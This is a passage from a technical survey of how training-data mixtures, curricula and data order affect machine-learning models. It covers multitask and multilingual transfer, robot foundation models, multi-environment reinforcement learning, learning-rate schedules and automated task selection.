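Joint training can also help with tasks that weren't in the training mixture. The main early evidence came from instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction in ordinary language. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on about 60 datasets, sorted into 12 groups such as translation and reading comprehension. To test the model on one group, they left that whole group out of training. The model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had any examples in the prompt. Training on more groups improved results on the groups left out. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up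 the small models' capacity.

Victor Sanh and colleagues published T0 a month later. It had 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 unseen datasets. Training on many tasks could therefore improve performance on unseen tasks in a much smaller model than FLAN, though T0 also differed from FLAN in design and pretraining.

Later projects used many more tasks. In 2022 Yizhong Wang and colleagues assembled 1,616 and found that performance on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, while more than about 64 examples per task added little. This fits the theory that the variety of tasks matters more than the amount of data on each. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues trained on up to 1,836 tasks the same year, but most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggested that the extra tasks may have been too similar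 to the earlier ones, or that instruction tuning may mostly teach a model to express what it learned in pretraining.

DeepMind's Gato, also from 2022, extended joint training beyond language. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters learned 604 tasks by imitation. With the same weights, it played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On more than 450 tasks it reached at least half of the expert's score, a modest standard. Gato gave weaker evidence than the language models did that joint training helps with unseen tasks. Its context was too short to hold useful demonstrations, so DeepMind fine-tuned it on each new task. The earlier training helped on most of the held-out tasks, but not on the Atari game Boxing, whose images looked unlike most of the other data.

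### Many languages

Languages are a convenient test of joint training because the task stays the same and only the language changes. In 2019 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook compared models of equal size trained on 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved performance in languages with little training text. Beyond 15, performance fell in every language, a decline researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Average accuracy on a test of logical inference was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

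In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured in much more detail how much one language helps another, using 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained a model on an equal mixture of two languages and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the other language makes no difference, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is positive if it needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more.

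The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated scores for the remaining pairs among 38 languages. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the typical second language slowed learning of the first even when the two shared a writing system. Because the scores are normalised, they are more reliable for comparing pairs than for working out exactly how many extra tokens a pair needs. Closely related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese did help each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

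If training on one language improved a model's performance in another, the reverse was not necessarily true. Across all language pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11, which is close to zero. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Farsi did not. A developer therefore has to measure transfer in both directions.

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss on each language when a model learns K languages in equal shares:

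L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens per language, L∞ is the loss that remains however large N and D get, and the other letters are fitted constants. The term with N grows as languages are added, because they must share the model's capacity. The term with D shrinks slightly, because training on each language helps the model a little with the others.

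To serve four times as many languages without losing quality in any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is about 32% less text per language. Training computation rises to about 3.8 times as much (1.4 × 2.74), so the computation per language hardly changes. By this estimate, joint training mainly reduces the text needed per language, which helps most with languages that have little text.

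A multilingual model can also be a useful starting point for a model of one language. The fine-tuned multilingual model at first performed better than a model trained from scratch, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. In the ImageNet experiments, pretraining also lost its advantage once the target task had enough data and training time.

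### Many robot bodies

Robot data is scarce, and different robots have different arms, grippers and cameras, so the same movement can require different commands. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of academic laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot trajectories from 22 types of robot. RT-1-X, a model trained on a mixture of this data, succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratories' own methods on robots with little data. When a robot had plenty of data, RT-1-X did worse than a model trained on that robot's data alone. A much larger model, RT-2-X, did better than both, which suggests that RT-1-X lacked the capacity to learn from the whole mixture.

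Companies have since reported stronger results in their own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one set of weights that controls a pair of small arms (ALOHA), a pair of larger Franka arms and a humanoid. Each robot could perform some tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Data from other robots helped the humanoid most, since it had the least data of its own, and helped ALOHA, which already had a large dataset, much less. The company's training method for sharing movements between robots increased the gains for both pairs of arms but helped the humanoid less, perhaps because its body is so different.

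Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested its model on folding shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data included folding by smaller robots but none by these arms. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. However, the dataset was so large that Ai and colleagues found it hard to be sure which tasks were really new.

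Two of their experiments are relevant to joint training more generally. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data clearly harmed performance on new tasks, while removing a random 20% harmed it much less. Adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding could make the model worse, unless labels in the prompt gave the speed and quality of each recording. Without labels, the model had to imitate good and bad folding in the same situation, but labels let it learn both and then fold well on request, so more data kept helping.

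Robot models have done less well in outside tests, although these tests have not directly examined the two companies' claims. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons run in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, where local staff set the tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking or handling cloth. The average success rate was 30.7% on the easier tasks and 0.4% on the hardest. The trials included an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, but neither π0.7 nor Gemini Robotics. They also used a separately trained version of each model for each robot body, so they did not test whether one set of weights can control several bodies.

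With 100 demonstrations of each task, π0.5 reached 84% on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot, averaged over five tasks on each. No model completed any task on a humanoid. The ranking of the models also varied widely between robots, so a model that adapts well to one robot may adapt poorly to another.

### Reinforcement learning in many environments

In reinforcement learning (RL) for language models, an environment supplies problems, any tools the model may use, and a verifier, which is a program or another model that scores each attempt. Developers now train on many environments in one run. One large example is Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main RL stage with 21 environments and 37 datasets, covering mathematics, code, science, safety, puzzles, long documents and software tool use. In each update,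 the algorithm drew 256 problems, an average of only about 12 per environment, and the model made 16 attempts at each problem, or 4,096 in all. NVIDIA puts the total at about 1.2 million attempts, which would be roughly 290 updates.

NVIDIA found that training on all the environments together gave steady gains, while training on one at a time caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. The report gives no figures for those regressions. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), which describes an earlier and smaller model, does show scores on a wide range of benchmarks rising during a single joint run. Even so, NVIDIA moved long software-engineering jobs to a separate stage because they were so slow that they delayed everything else.

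Training on one kind of task does not always harm performance on others. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained a separate version of that model on each of five datasets. The version trained to work with documents gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of tool use, although its training included no such tools. Each run trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the damage to other skills. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the datasets and so has an interest in the result.

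Some developers no longer rely on joint RL alone. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) states that joint RL struggled to produce good performance across several domains, even with a carefully balanced mixture. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives competing updates as a reason to avoid joint RL. Both projects trained a specialist for each domain, then combined the specialists through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate them. The student writes its own answer to a problem, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token. The standard method then makes the student more likely to produce tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability than the student does. The KMed developers instead compared the specialist's probabilities with those of its own base model, so that the student would learn what the specialist's training had added.

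*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests a variant of this approach in which four specialists teach one student. It reports that the student averaged 58.8 over four tasks, against 47.7 for joint RL. Joint RL still scored higher than the specialists, which averaged 44.7 on their own tasks.

Distillation still updates shared parameters, so interference can return. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried five ways of distilling mathematics, code and instruction-following specialists into one model, and none preserved performance in every domain. Combining domains in one model may work only when they have something in common. In the small artificial environments of *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), skills transferred from one to another when both required compatible patterns of planning.

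NVIDIA combined the two approaches in its next model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that the Super model first went through 120 steps of joint RL. NVIDIA then trained specialists from that common starting point and distilled them back into it. Some benchmarks peaked after a few steps of distillation and then declined, so NVIDIA changed the mixture weights partway through. For the first 30 steps, 60% of the problems went to the specialists in computer tasks and reasoning, where progress was fastest. For the next 40, NVIDIA removed those two specialists and assigned 90% of the problems to specialists in conversation and vision. It used the other 10% to keep the model close to what it had already learned.

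## When the order of training data matters

Changing the training mixture partway through, as NVIDIA did, alters both what a model trains on and when. To study order alone, researchers train models on the same examples in different orders. In these experiments, easy-to-hard order has sometimes helped, often made little difference and occasionally hurt performance.

### Difficulty scores and pacing rules

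To build a curriculum as Bengio and colleagues defined it in 2009, with a mixture that widens until it matches the target, researchers need a difficulty score, which ranks the examples, and a pacing rule, which sets how quickly the harder ones enter. If d(z) is the score of example z and c(t) is a cut-off that rises during training, the simplest weights are

Wₜ(z) = 1 if d(z) ≤ c(t), and 0 otherwise.

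No example's weight falls during training, and once c(t) passes the highest score, the learner trains on everything. Language models usually go through most of their data only once, so researchers often just sort the text from easy to hard. A sorted pass doesn't meet the 2009 definition, because the model stops seeing easy examples and finishes on hard ones alone. By then it may have forgotten some of what it learned from the easy ones.

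A difficulty score can depend on which model does the scoring. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, define an example's ideal difficulty as the loss that the best possible model would still have on it. They write this loss as Ψ². For linear regression, they proved that one training step reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones by an average of

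C − 4η² · Ψ² · E[r²]

where η sets the size of the step, E[r²] is the average squared length of the input vector, and C does not depend on Ψ. Harder examples therefore bring slower progress. A hard example in this sense is one that even the best model gets wrong, perhaps because its label is mistaken, so fitting it pulls the weights away from their best values.

Weinshall and colleagues also showed that, under some further assumptions, among examples that are equally difficult for the best model, learning is fastest on those the current model gets most wrong. The most useful examples are therefore easy for the best model but hard for the current one. Starting with easy examples and starting with hard ones can both be good advice, depending on which model's errors are used to measure difficulty. In reinforcement learning, difficulty can also be measured by the learner's current success rate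 on each problem.

Curricula also vary in how quickly they move from easy to hard data. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned to predict the output of a number generator. Its training data came entirely from an easier generator at first, then shifted to the target generator over 100,000 steps. Of four pacing rules, exponentially reducing the easier generator's share of the data worked best.

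### Early experiments

Elman's 1993 network predicted the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with embedded clauses. It failed when it trained on all the sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences or when its memory was short at first and gradually grew. In 1999 Rohde and Plaut trained similar networks successfully without either restriction. Starting small hindered learning as they made their artificial languages more like English by adding rules of meaning to those of grammar.

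Bengio and colleagues tested a two-stage curriculum on a network that sorted small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. It did best when it switched after 128 of at most 256 passes through the data, the latest switch they tried. Because the curriculum network had seen more examples in total than one trained only on the full range, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together. Its error was significantly higher than the best curriculum network's, and about the same as with a switch after 16 passes.

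In their other main experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to rank possible next words in text from Wikipedia. The curriculum started with passages containing only the 5,000 most common words and added 5,000 words to the vocabulary on each pass, up to 20,000. After about a billion updates, the curriculum network overtook one trained without a curriculum. Its final error, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank, was 2.78 against 2.83. The difference is statistically significant but small, equivalent to about a 5% better rank if the logarithms are natural. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples act like a smoothed version of the full problem, which guides training toward a better solution before the details are introduced.

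Weinshall and colleagues ranked images by difficulty using a larger network already trained on a different task. Image classifiers always learned faster with this curriculum, especially at the start. Final accuracy improved only sometimes, mainly when the task was hard, the network was small or the training settings heavily restricted the weights. Early in training, easy examples gave a more accurate estimate of the overall gradient than hard ones did, but the difference was insignificant after 20 passes through the data.

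Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020). They compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders, all with a training set that grew over time. Curricula did not help in standard training, but easy-first order did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong. Both results fit the theory, because faster early learning matters most when training stops early, and even the best model should disagree with the label on a mislabelled picture. Wu and colleagues warned against generalising to very different tasks, since they had used only four datasets of everyday objects and food.

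### A problem where order provably helps

The clearest theoretical case concerns parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Suppose each example shows 100 lights, and the answer is "odd" if an odd number of lights in a secret group of ten are on. The learner has to discover the group from the examples.

When each light is on half the time, no single light gives any information about the answer. The chance of "odd" is exactly 50% whether a light in the secret group is on or off. A network that starts without knowing the group therefore gets almost no gradient pointing towards the right lights.

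Now suppose each light is on only 5% of the time. Usually none or one of the secret ten is on, so each of them has a visible effect:

| What the learner observes | Chance of "odd", lights on 5% of the time | Chance of "odd", lights on 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A light in the secret group is on | 69% | 50% |
| A light in the secret group is off | 31% | 50% |
| A light outside the group is on or off | 33% | 50% |

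From these sparse examples, the network can learn which lights matter. When it then moves to the dense examples, it only has to learn how the answer depends on how many of those ten lights are on.

Shuffling the two kinds of example together makes the clue harder to detect. If one example in a hundred is sparse, the chance that the answer is "odd" is 50.0% when a light in the secret group is on and 49.6% when it is off. For a light outside the group, the figures are 50.0% and 49.7%. To tell which lights are in the group, the network has to distinguish a gap of about 0.4 percentage points from one of about 0.3.

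In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi proved a case of this idea for gradient descent with random noise added to each step. For a certain range of settings, a two-layer network can learn large parities if it trains on the sparse examples first. No fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, can learn them from the shuffled examples in the same number of steps.

The theorem is about the number of training steps, so a network might still learn from shuffled examples with longer training. It also relies on the sparse and dense examples sharing one secret group, which allows what the network learns in the first stage to transfer to the second. Not every problem has an easy version that helps in this way. In an earlier mathematical study of parities, Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel identified another class of functions for which curricula with a limited number of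 stages bring no benefit.

### Sorting pretraining text

Pretraining on web text resembles the conditions in which Wu and colleagues found a benefit, because a model usually processes each page once and many pages are poor quality. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six difficulty scores. They compared fully sorted text with two less strict kinds of curriculum. Their main runs used models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and 10 to 20 billion tokens, so they mostly tested the early and middle parts of training.

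In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same passages from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, either in random order or sorted by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. Passages with higher scores tended to be harder for trained models to predict, with correlations of 0.62, 0.73 and 0.76 respectively.

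The four orders looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens. By 300 billion tokens, the loss of the smaller models trained in random order had started to rise again, and the output layer in models of up to 160 million parameters showed signs of running out of capacity. Sorted text largely prevented this. At 410 million parameters the differences had nearly disappeared, and a comparison of random and verb-variety order at 1 billion parameters showed no evidence of a lasting advantage.

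Sorting the training data also helped some skills and hurt others. On a test of English grammar, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points.

These effects are hard to attribute to difficulty, because sorting the text by difficulty also sorted it by source. Word-frequency order put much of the code from GitHub early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late, so the order of subjects may have helped or hurt the models. In one small model, reversing the verb-variety order removed most of its accuracy advantage, but this also reversed the order of the sources, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

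*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, has a similar problem of interpretation. The model's developers first compared two trial runs of 10 billion tokens. One run used random order, while the other ordered general text from simple to complex vocabulary and kept code and mathematics shuffled throughout. The table gives bits per byte, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

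| Test | Random order | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| School science (ARC) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

Scores on the technical subjects improved, although the developers had not sorted the text for those subjects. Scores on the general tests, which depend more on the sorted text, fell slightly. The curriculum run ended on text with unusually complex vocabulary, which may have been poor preparation for the general tests.

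The large coding gain is weak evidence for the curriculum. The two coding evaluations did not use matched samples, and the developers say the difference indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. They also removed garbled, extremely complex documents from the curriculum run but not from the random one, so the runs differed in content as well as order. They still used the curriculum for roughly the first trillion tokens of the full model's training.

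The developers left code and mathematics unsorted because vocabulary was a poor guide to difficulty in both. Their score ranked a program that builds maps among the three easiest of 25,000 code documents, and a two-line script that loads a file among the three hardest. In mathematics, it ranked a one-line statement that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) as harder than a long puzzle about connecting points around obstacles.

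### Sorting examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows cleaner comparisons because the datasets are small and often cover one subject. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by each of ten scores, in both ascending and descending order. The scores included the number of reasoning steps, the model's success rate and its uncertainty about each token. The table shows some of the results for reasoning steps. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

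| Model | Test | Random | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

Putting long problems first worked best on GSM8K for all three models, but putting short problems first worked best on MATH for two of them. The patterns differed for other scores, and Jia and colleagues concluded that no order was best everywhere. Some of the variation is probably noise. Each test had 512 problems, so two equally good models could differ by about 4 percentage points by chance, and a comparison of 20 orders across three models should produce a few larger differences.

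*Ladders of Thought* (2026) supports the traditional easy-to-hard order. In its experiments, models trained on written reasoning reached higher final accuracy with that order than with random order. Hard-to-easy order was worst throughout training. A curriculum that adapted to the model's progress did better than any of the fixed orders.

In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) offer an explanation for such disagreements. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles, artificial mathematics problems and programming, dividing each dataset into four or five difficulty levels. One schedule went from easy to hard, another was random, and a third went from easy to hard but drew half of each stage's examples at random.

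| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

A different schedule won on each task. To explain this, Ding and Ye used the dot product of gradients, which also determines whether tasks interfere in joint training. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for difficulty levels i and j, the relative transfer from j to i is

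Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ).

A value of 0.8 means that a small training step on level j reduces the loss on level i by 80% as much as a step on level i itself would.

In Sudoku, relative transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was strong, so the model could finish training on hard puzzles alone and keep improving on easy ones. In mathematics and programming, this transfer was much weaker, and a final stage of hard problems did little to maintain the earlier skills. Ding and Ye built a schedule that measured relative transfer and brought back the levels that needed more practice. It scored 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on mathematics and 61.9% on programming, beating all three fixed schedules on every task. On this account, an easy-to-hard order works when the hard examples also exercise the easy skills. Otherwise, the model needs to keep practising the easy examples, as the 2009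 definition required.

### How the learning rate changes the best order

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. Developers usually lower it during training because smaller updates at the end help the model converge, so the last data in a curriculum produces the smallest updates. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of the data accounts for 19% of the sum of all the learning rates, and the last tenth for only 1%. But late data is followed by less training that could overwrite its effects.

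This conflict matters most for curricula that save the best data for last. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on text in ascending order of quality. This order clearly beat random shuffling when the learning rate was constant, but much of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell during training, as it usually does. They proposed lowering the rate less, or replacing the decay with averaging the weights of several late copies of the model. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, their changes raised average benchmark scores by 1.64% over random shuffling.

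Changing only the learning rate can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs testing when to introduce a fixed amount of high-quality data. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10% to 48% came from a collection of high-quality mathematics.

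When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, the model learned more mathematics if the mathematical text entered early, mixed with web text, but when the rate stayed constant, it learned more if all the mathematics came at the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics entered and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best schedule lowered the rate only during the last 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics.

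Other developers have seen the same interaction. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of high-quality data in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but hurt slightly when the rate had been falling gradually all along. The developers suggest that the rate in the second case was too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

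High-quality data sometimes helps most when it comes before the very end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models trained with a learning rate falling to zero had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), researchers measured a finished model's loss on its own training data, in the original order. They then retrained models with the same high-quality data placed at different points. Results were best when the data was placed where the first model's loss had been lowest, which could be well before the end if the learning rate fell in sudden steps.

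Some small open models now use these remedies. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of a curriculum in which the learning rate fell only to a third of its peak, compared with a three-hundredth in the standard setting, and the last six saved copies of the weights were averaged. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a similar method, which keeps the learning rate constant near the end of training and averages six copies.

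The learning rate also complicates comparisons between the experiments on sorted pretraining text. Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's original settings, which lower the rate during training, so the passages they placed late produced smaller updates. *ZGCM-1* used a constant rate, so the updates from its late, complex text were not reduced in this way. The different results may partly reflect the learning rates, along with differences in model size and sorting method.

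## Choosing and generating tasks in reinforcement learning

When a model learns by imitating example answers, even a problem far beyond its ability provides some training signal, because the example includes the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns nothing from problems it never solves or always solves. The best problems for RL therefore change as the model improves.

### Success rates and the training signal

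Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the model passes with probability p. Many RL algorithms compare each attempt with the average score, which is p. A pass is then worth 1 − p and a failure is worth −p. The average square of these values is the variance of the score:

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p).

The variance is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always passes or always fails.

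The algorithm doesn't know p, so it usually estimates the average from a group of G attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, none differs from the average and the group has no effect on the weights. The probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The table gives the results for groups of 16. The last column is the average number of attempts needed to get one group with both passes and failures.

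| Success rate p | Variance | Groups with no signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 98% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 85% | 108 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 19% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 19% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 85% | 108 |

Larger groups of attempts are more likely to provide a training signal on hard problems. With 64 attempts per group, 53% of groups provide no signal at a success rate of 0.01, but every problem then takes four times as much compute.

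High variance doesn't guarantee that a problem is worth practising. If a model answers a true-or-false question by guessing, p is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but the reward only reinforces whatever reasoning happened to precede a lucky guess.

### Filtering by success rate

The simplest teacher discards problems that produce no signal. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe an open-source RL system for language models that does this during training, a method they call dynamic sampling:

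1. Draw a batch of problems and sample 16 answers to each.
2. Score the answers.
3. Discard every problem whose answers were all correct or all wrong.
4. Keep drawing problems until the batch is full, then update the weights.

Without the filter, the share of problems that the model always solved kept growing, so each batch contained less to learn from. Dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Yu and colleagues added it after four other changes, so it might have produced a different gain on its own. The extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because each round took about as long as generating its longest answers and the model needed fewer rounds.

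The filter also changes the mixture of problems. Suppose half of the problems in a dataset have a success rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.5. Only 15% of the groups for the hard problems pass the filter, compared with almost all the others, so hard problems make up about 13% of the training batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for this bias towards problems of medium difficulty, which might limit progress on the hardest problems the model can learn from. It proposes making more attempts at the harder problems instead.

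*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps groups of 16 attempts and gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems, though this can't help when all 16 attempts fail. The standard formula already gives rare correct answers some extra weight, because it divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. One correct answer among 16 gets a weight of about 3.9, while each of eight correct answers gets a weight of 1.

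Success rate on training problems can also be a poor guide to ability. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on the training set often correlated only weakly with accuracy on separate test problems, which they attributed to overfitting. A filter that uses only training scores would count a memorised problem as one the model had learned to solve.

### Following the learner's progress

Another type of teacher measures how quickly the learner is improving. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, gave the teacher a fixed list of tasks and had it favour those with the steepest learning curves. In the simplest version, the teacher keeps a running estimate Q of progress on each task and updates it after each practice session:

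Q ← α · r + (1 − α) · Q

Here r is the change in the learner's score since it last practised the task, and α sets how much the latest change counts. The teacher usually picks the task with the largest absolute value of Q, and sometimes picks one at random.

For example, suppose a learner's accuracy has risen from 40% to 60% on two-digit addition, fallen from 95% to 85% on one-digit addition and stayed at zero on three-digit addition. If all the earlier estimates of progress were zero, two-digit addition comes first. One-digit addition comes next, because a falling score suggests the learner is forgetting. Three-digit addition gets only occasional random sessions until the learner starts to make progress on it.

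Matiisen and colleagues tested several versions of their teacher on nine-digit addition. The teachers beat both random task selection and the best hand-made curriculum when a single setting controlled the length of both numbers. When each length could be set separately, random selection was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat.

Their other test used mazes in the video game Minecraft. The final maze had four rooms separated by walls and lava, and the four earlier tasks had fewer rooms. A learner that trained only on the final maze made no progress, while one that trained on a uniform mixture of the five tasks improved slowly. The progress-based teacher did about as well as a hand-made curriculum and didn't need a person to decide when to move on, although a person had still designed the five tasks.

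A teacher that chooses tasks by the learner's recent progress can choose badly when a task is too hard or nearly mastered. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes a learner facing a hard task, A, and a harder task, B, which is easier to learn after A. At first the learner scores zero on both, so the teacher spends half the time on B, where practice is useless. Once the learner has nearly mastered A, small changes in its score can still register as progress, while its score on B stays at zero. The teacher may then keep assigning A when the learner should move on to B.

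Noise makes these problems worse. If a learner has a 50% success rate and the teacher measures it with 100 attempts, the measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 7 points, so the teacher could easily miss a real improvement of 2 points.

### Replaying informative levels

Measuring progress this way is impractical when a game can generate billions of levels, because the learner may play each one only a few times. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) proposed a teacher that can score a level after one playthrough.

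At each step, many RL algorithms already estimate how much reward the learner will collect in the rest of the level. The method scores each level by the average size of the error in these estimates. The error is small when a level is easy or far too hard, because the learner correctly predicts success or failure. It tends to be large on levels that the learner can sometimes complete, so the learner replays these levels most.

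The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

where

- P_S(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), with the highest-scoring level ranked first;
- P_C(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the learner last played the level;
- ρ and β are settings between 0 and 1.

On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, the best results came from setting both ρ and β to 0.1. The top-ranked level then gets about 99.9% of the probability in P_S, so the method depends on scores changing after each playthrough and on P_C, which refreshes old scores that no longer reflect the learner's ability. Jiang and colleagues found improvements only when they used both parts of the formula.

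The learners trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Replay raised the average score on new levels by 28% compared with choosing levels uniformly, and the gains were statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. A progress-based teacher similar to Matiisen's raised the average by 3%, but lowered the score in the space shooter StarPilot from 26.8 to 19.8.

In one set of mazes, a learner with 6,000 training levels and replay outperformed one that drew uniformly from all roughly 4 billion possible levels. But the teacher needed about 4,000 updates to find a useful curriculum, and until then it gave little extra weight to the levels that would have helped. Scoring levels by prediction error has another weakness when outcomes depend on chance. No learner can predict a coin toss, so a level decided by one would keep a high score even after the learner had nothing left to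 learn from it.

The original method chose from levels that a separate generator had already produced. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a later form that alternates between generating new levels and replaying old ones. New levels enter a store of limited size if their scores are high enough, and the lowest-scoring levels drop out.

### Designing tasks by regret

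A teacher can also build levels to suit the learner. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call this unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A person specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings.

Random settings rarely produce mazes with much structure. An adversary trained to make the learner fail has the opposite problem, since the surest way to cause failure is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, avoids both problems by training three networks:

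1. The adversary designs a maze.
2. The protagonist, which is the learner that matters, attempts it several times.
3. The antagonist, a second learner, attempts the same maze.
4. The adversary and the antagonist earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist learns to reduce this difference.

The difference estimates regret, the gap between a learner's score and the best score it could have got. A hypothetical example shows why the adversary would build hard but solvable mazes.

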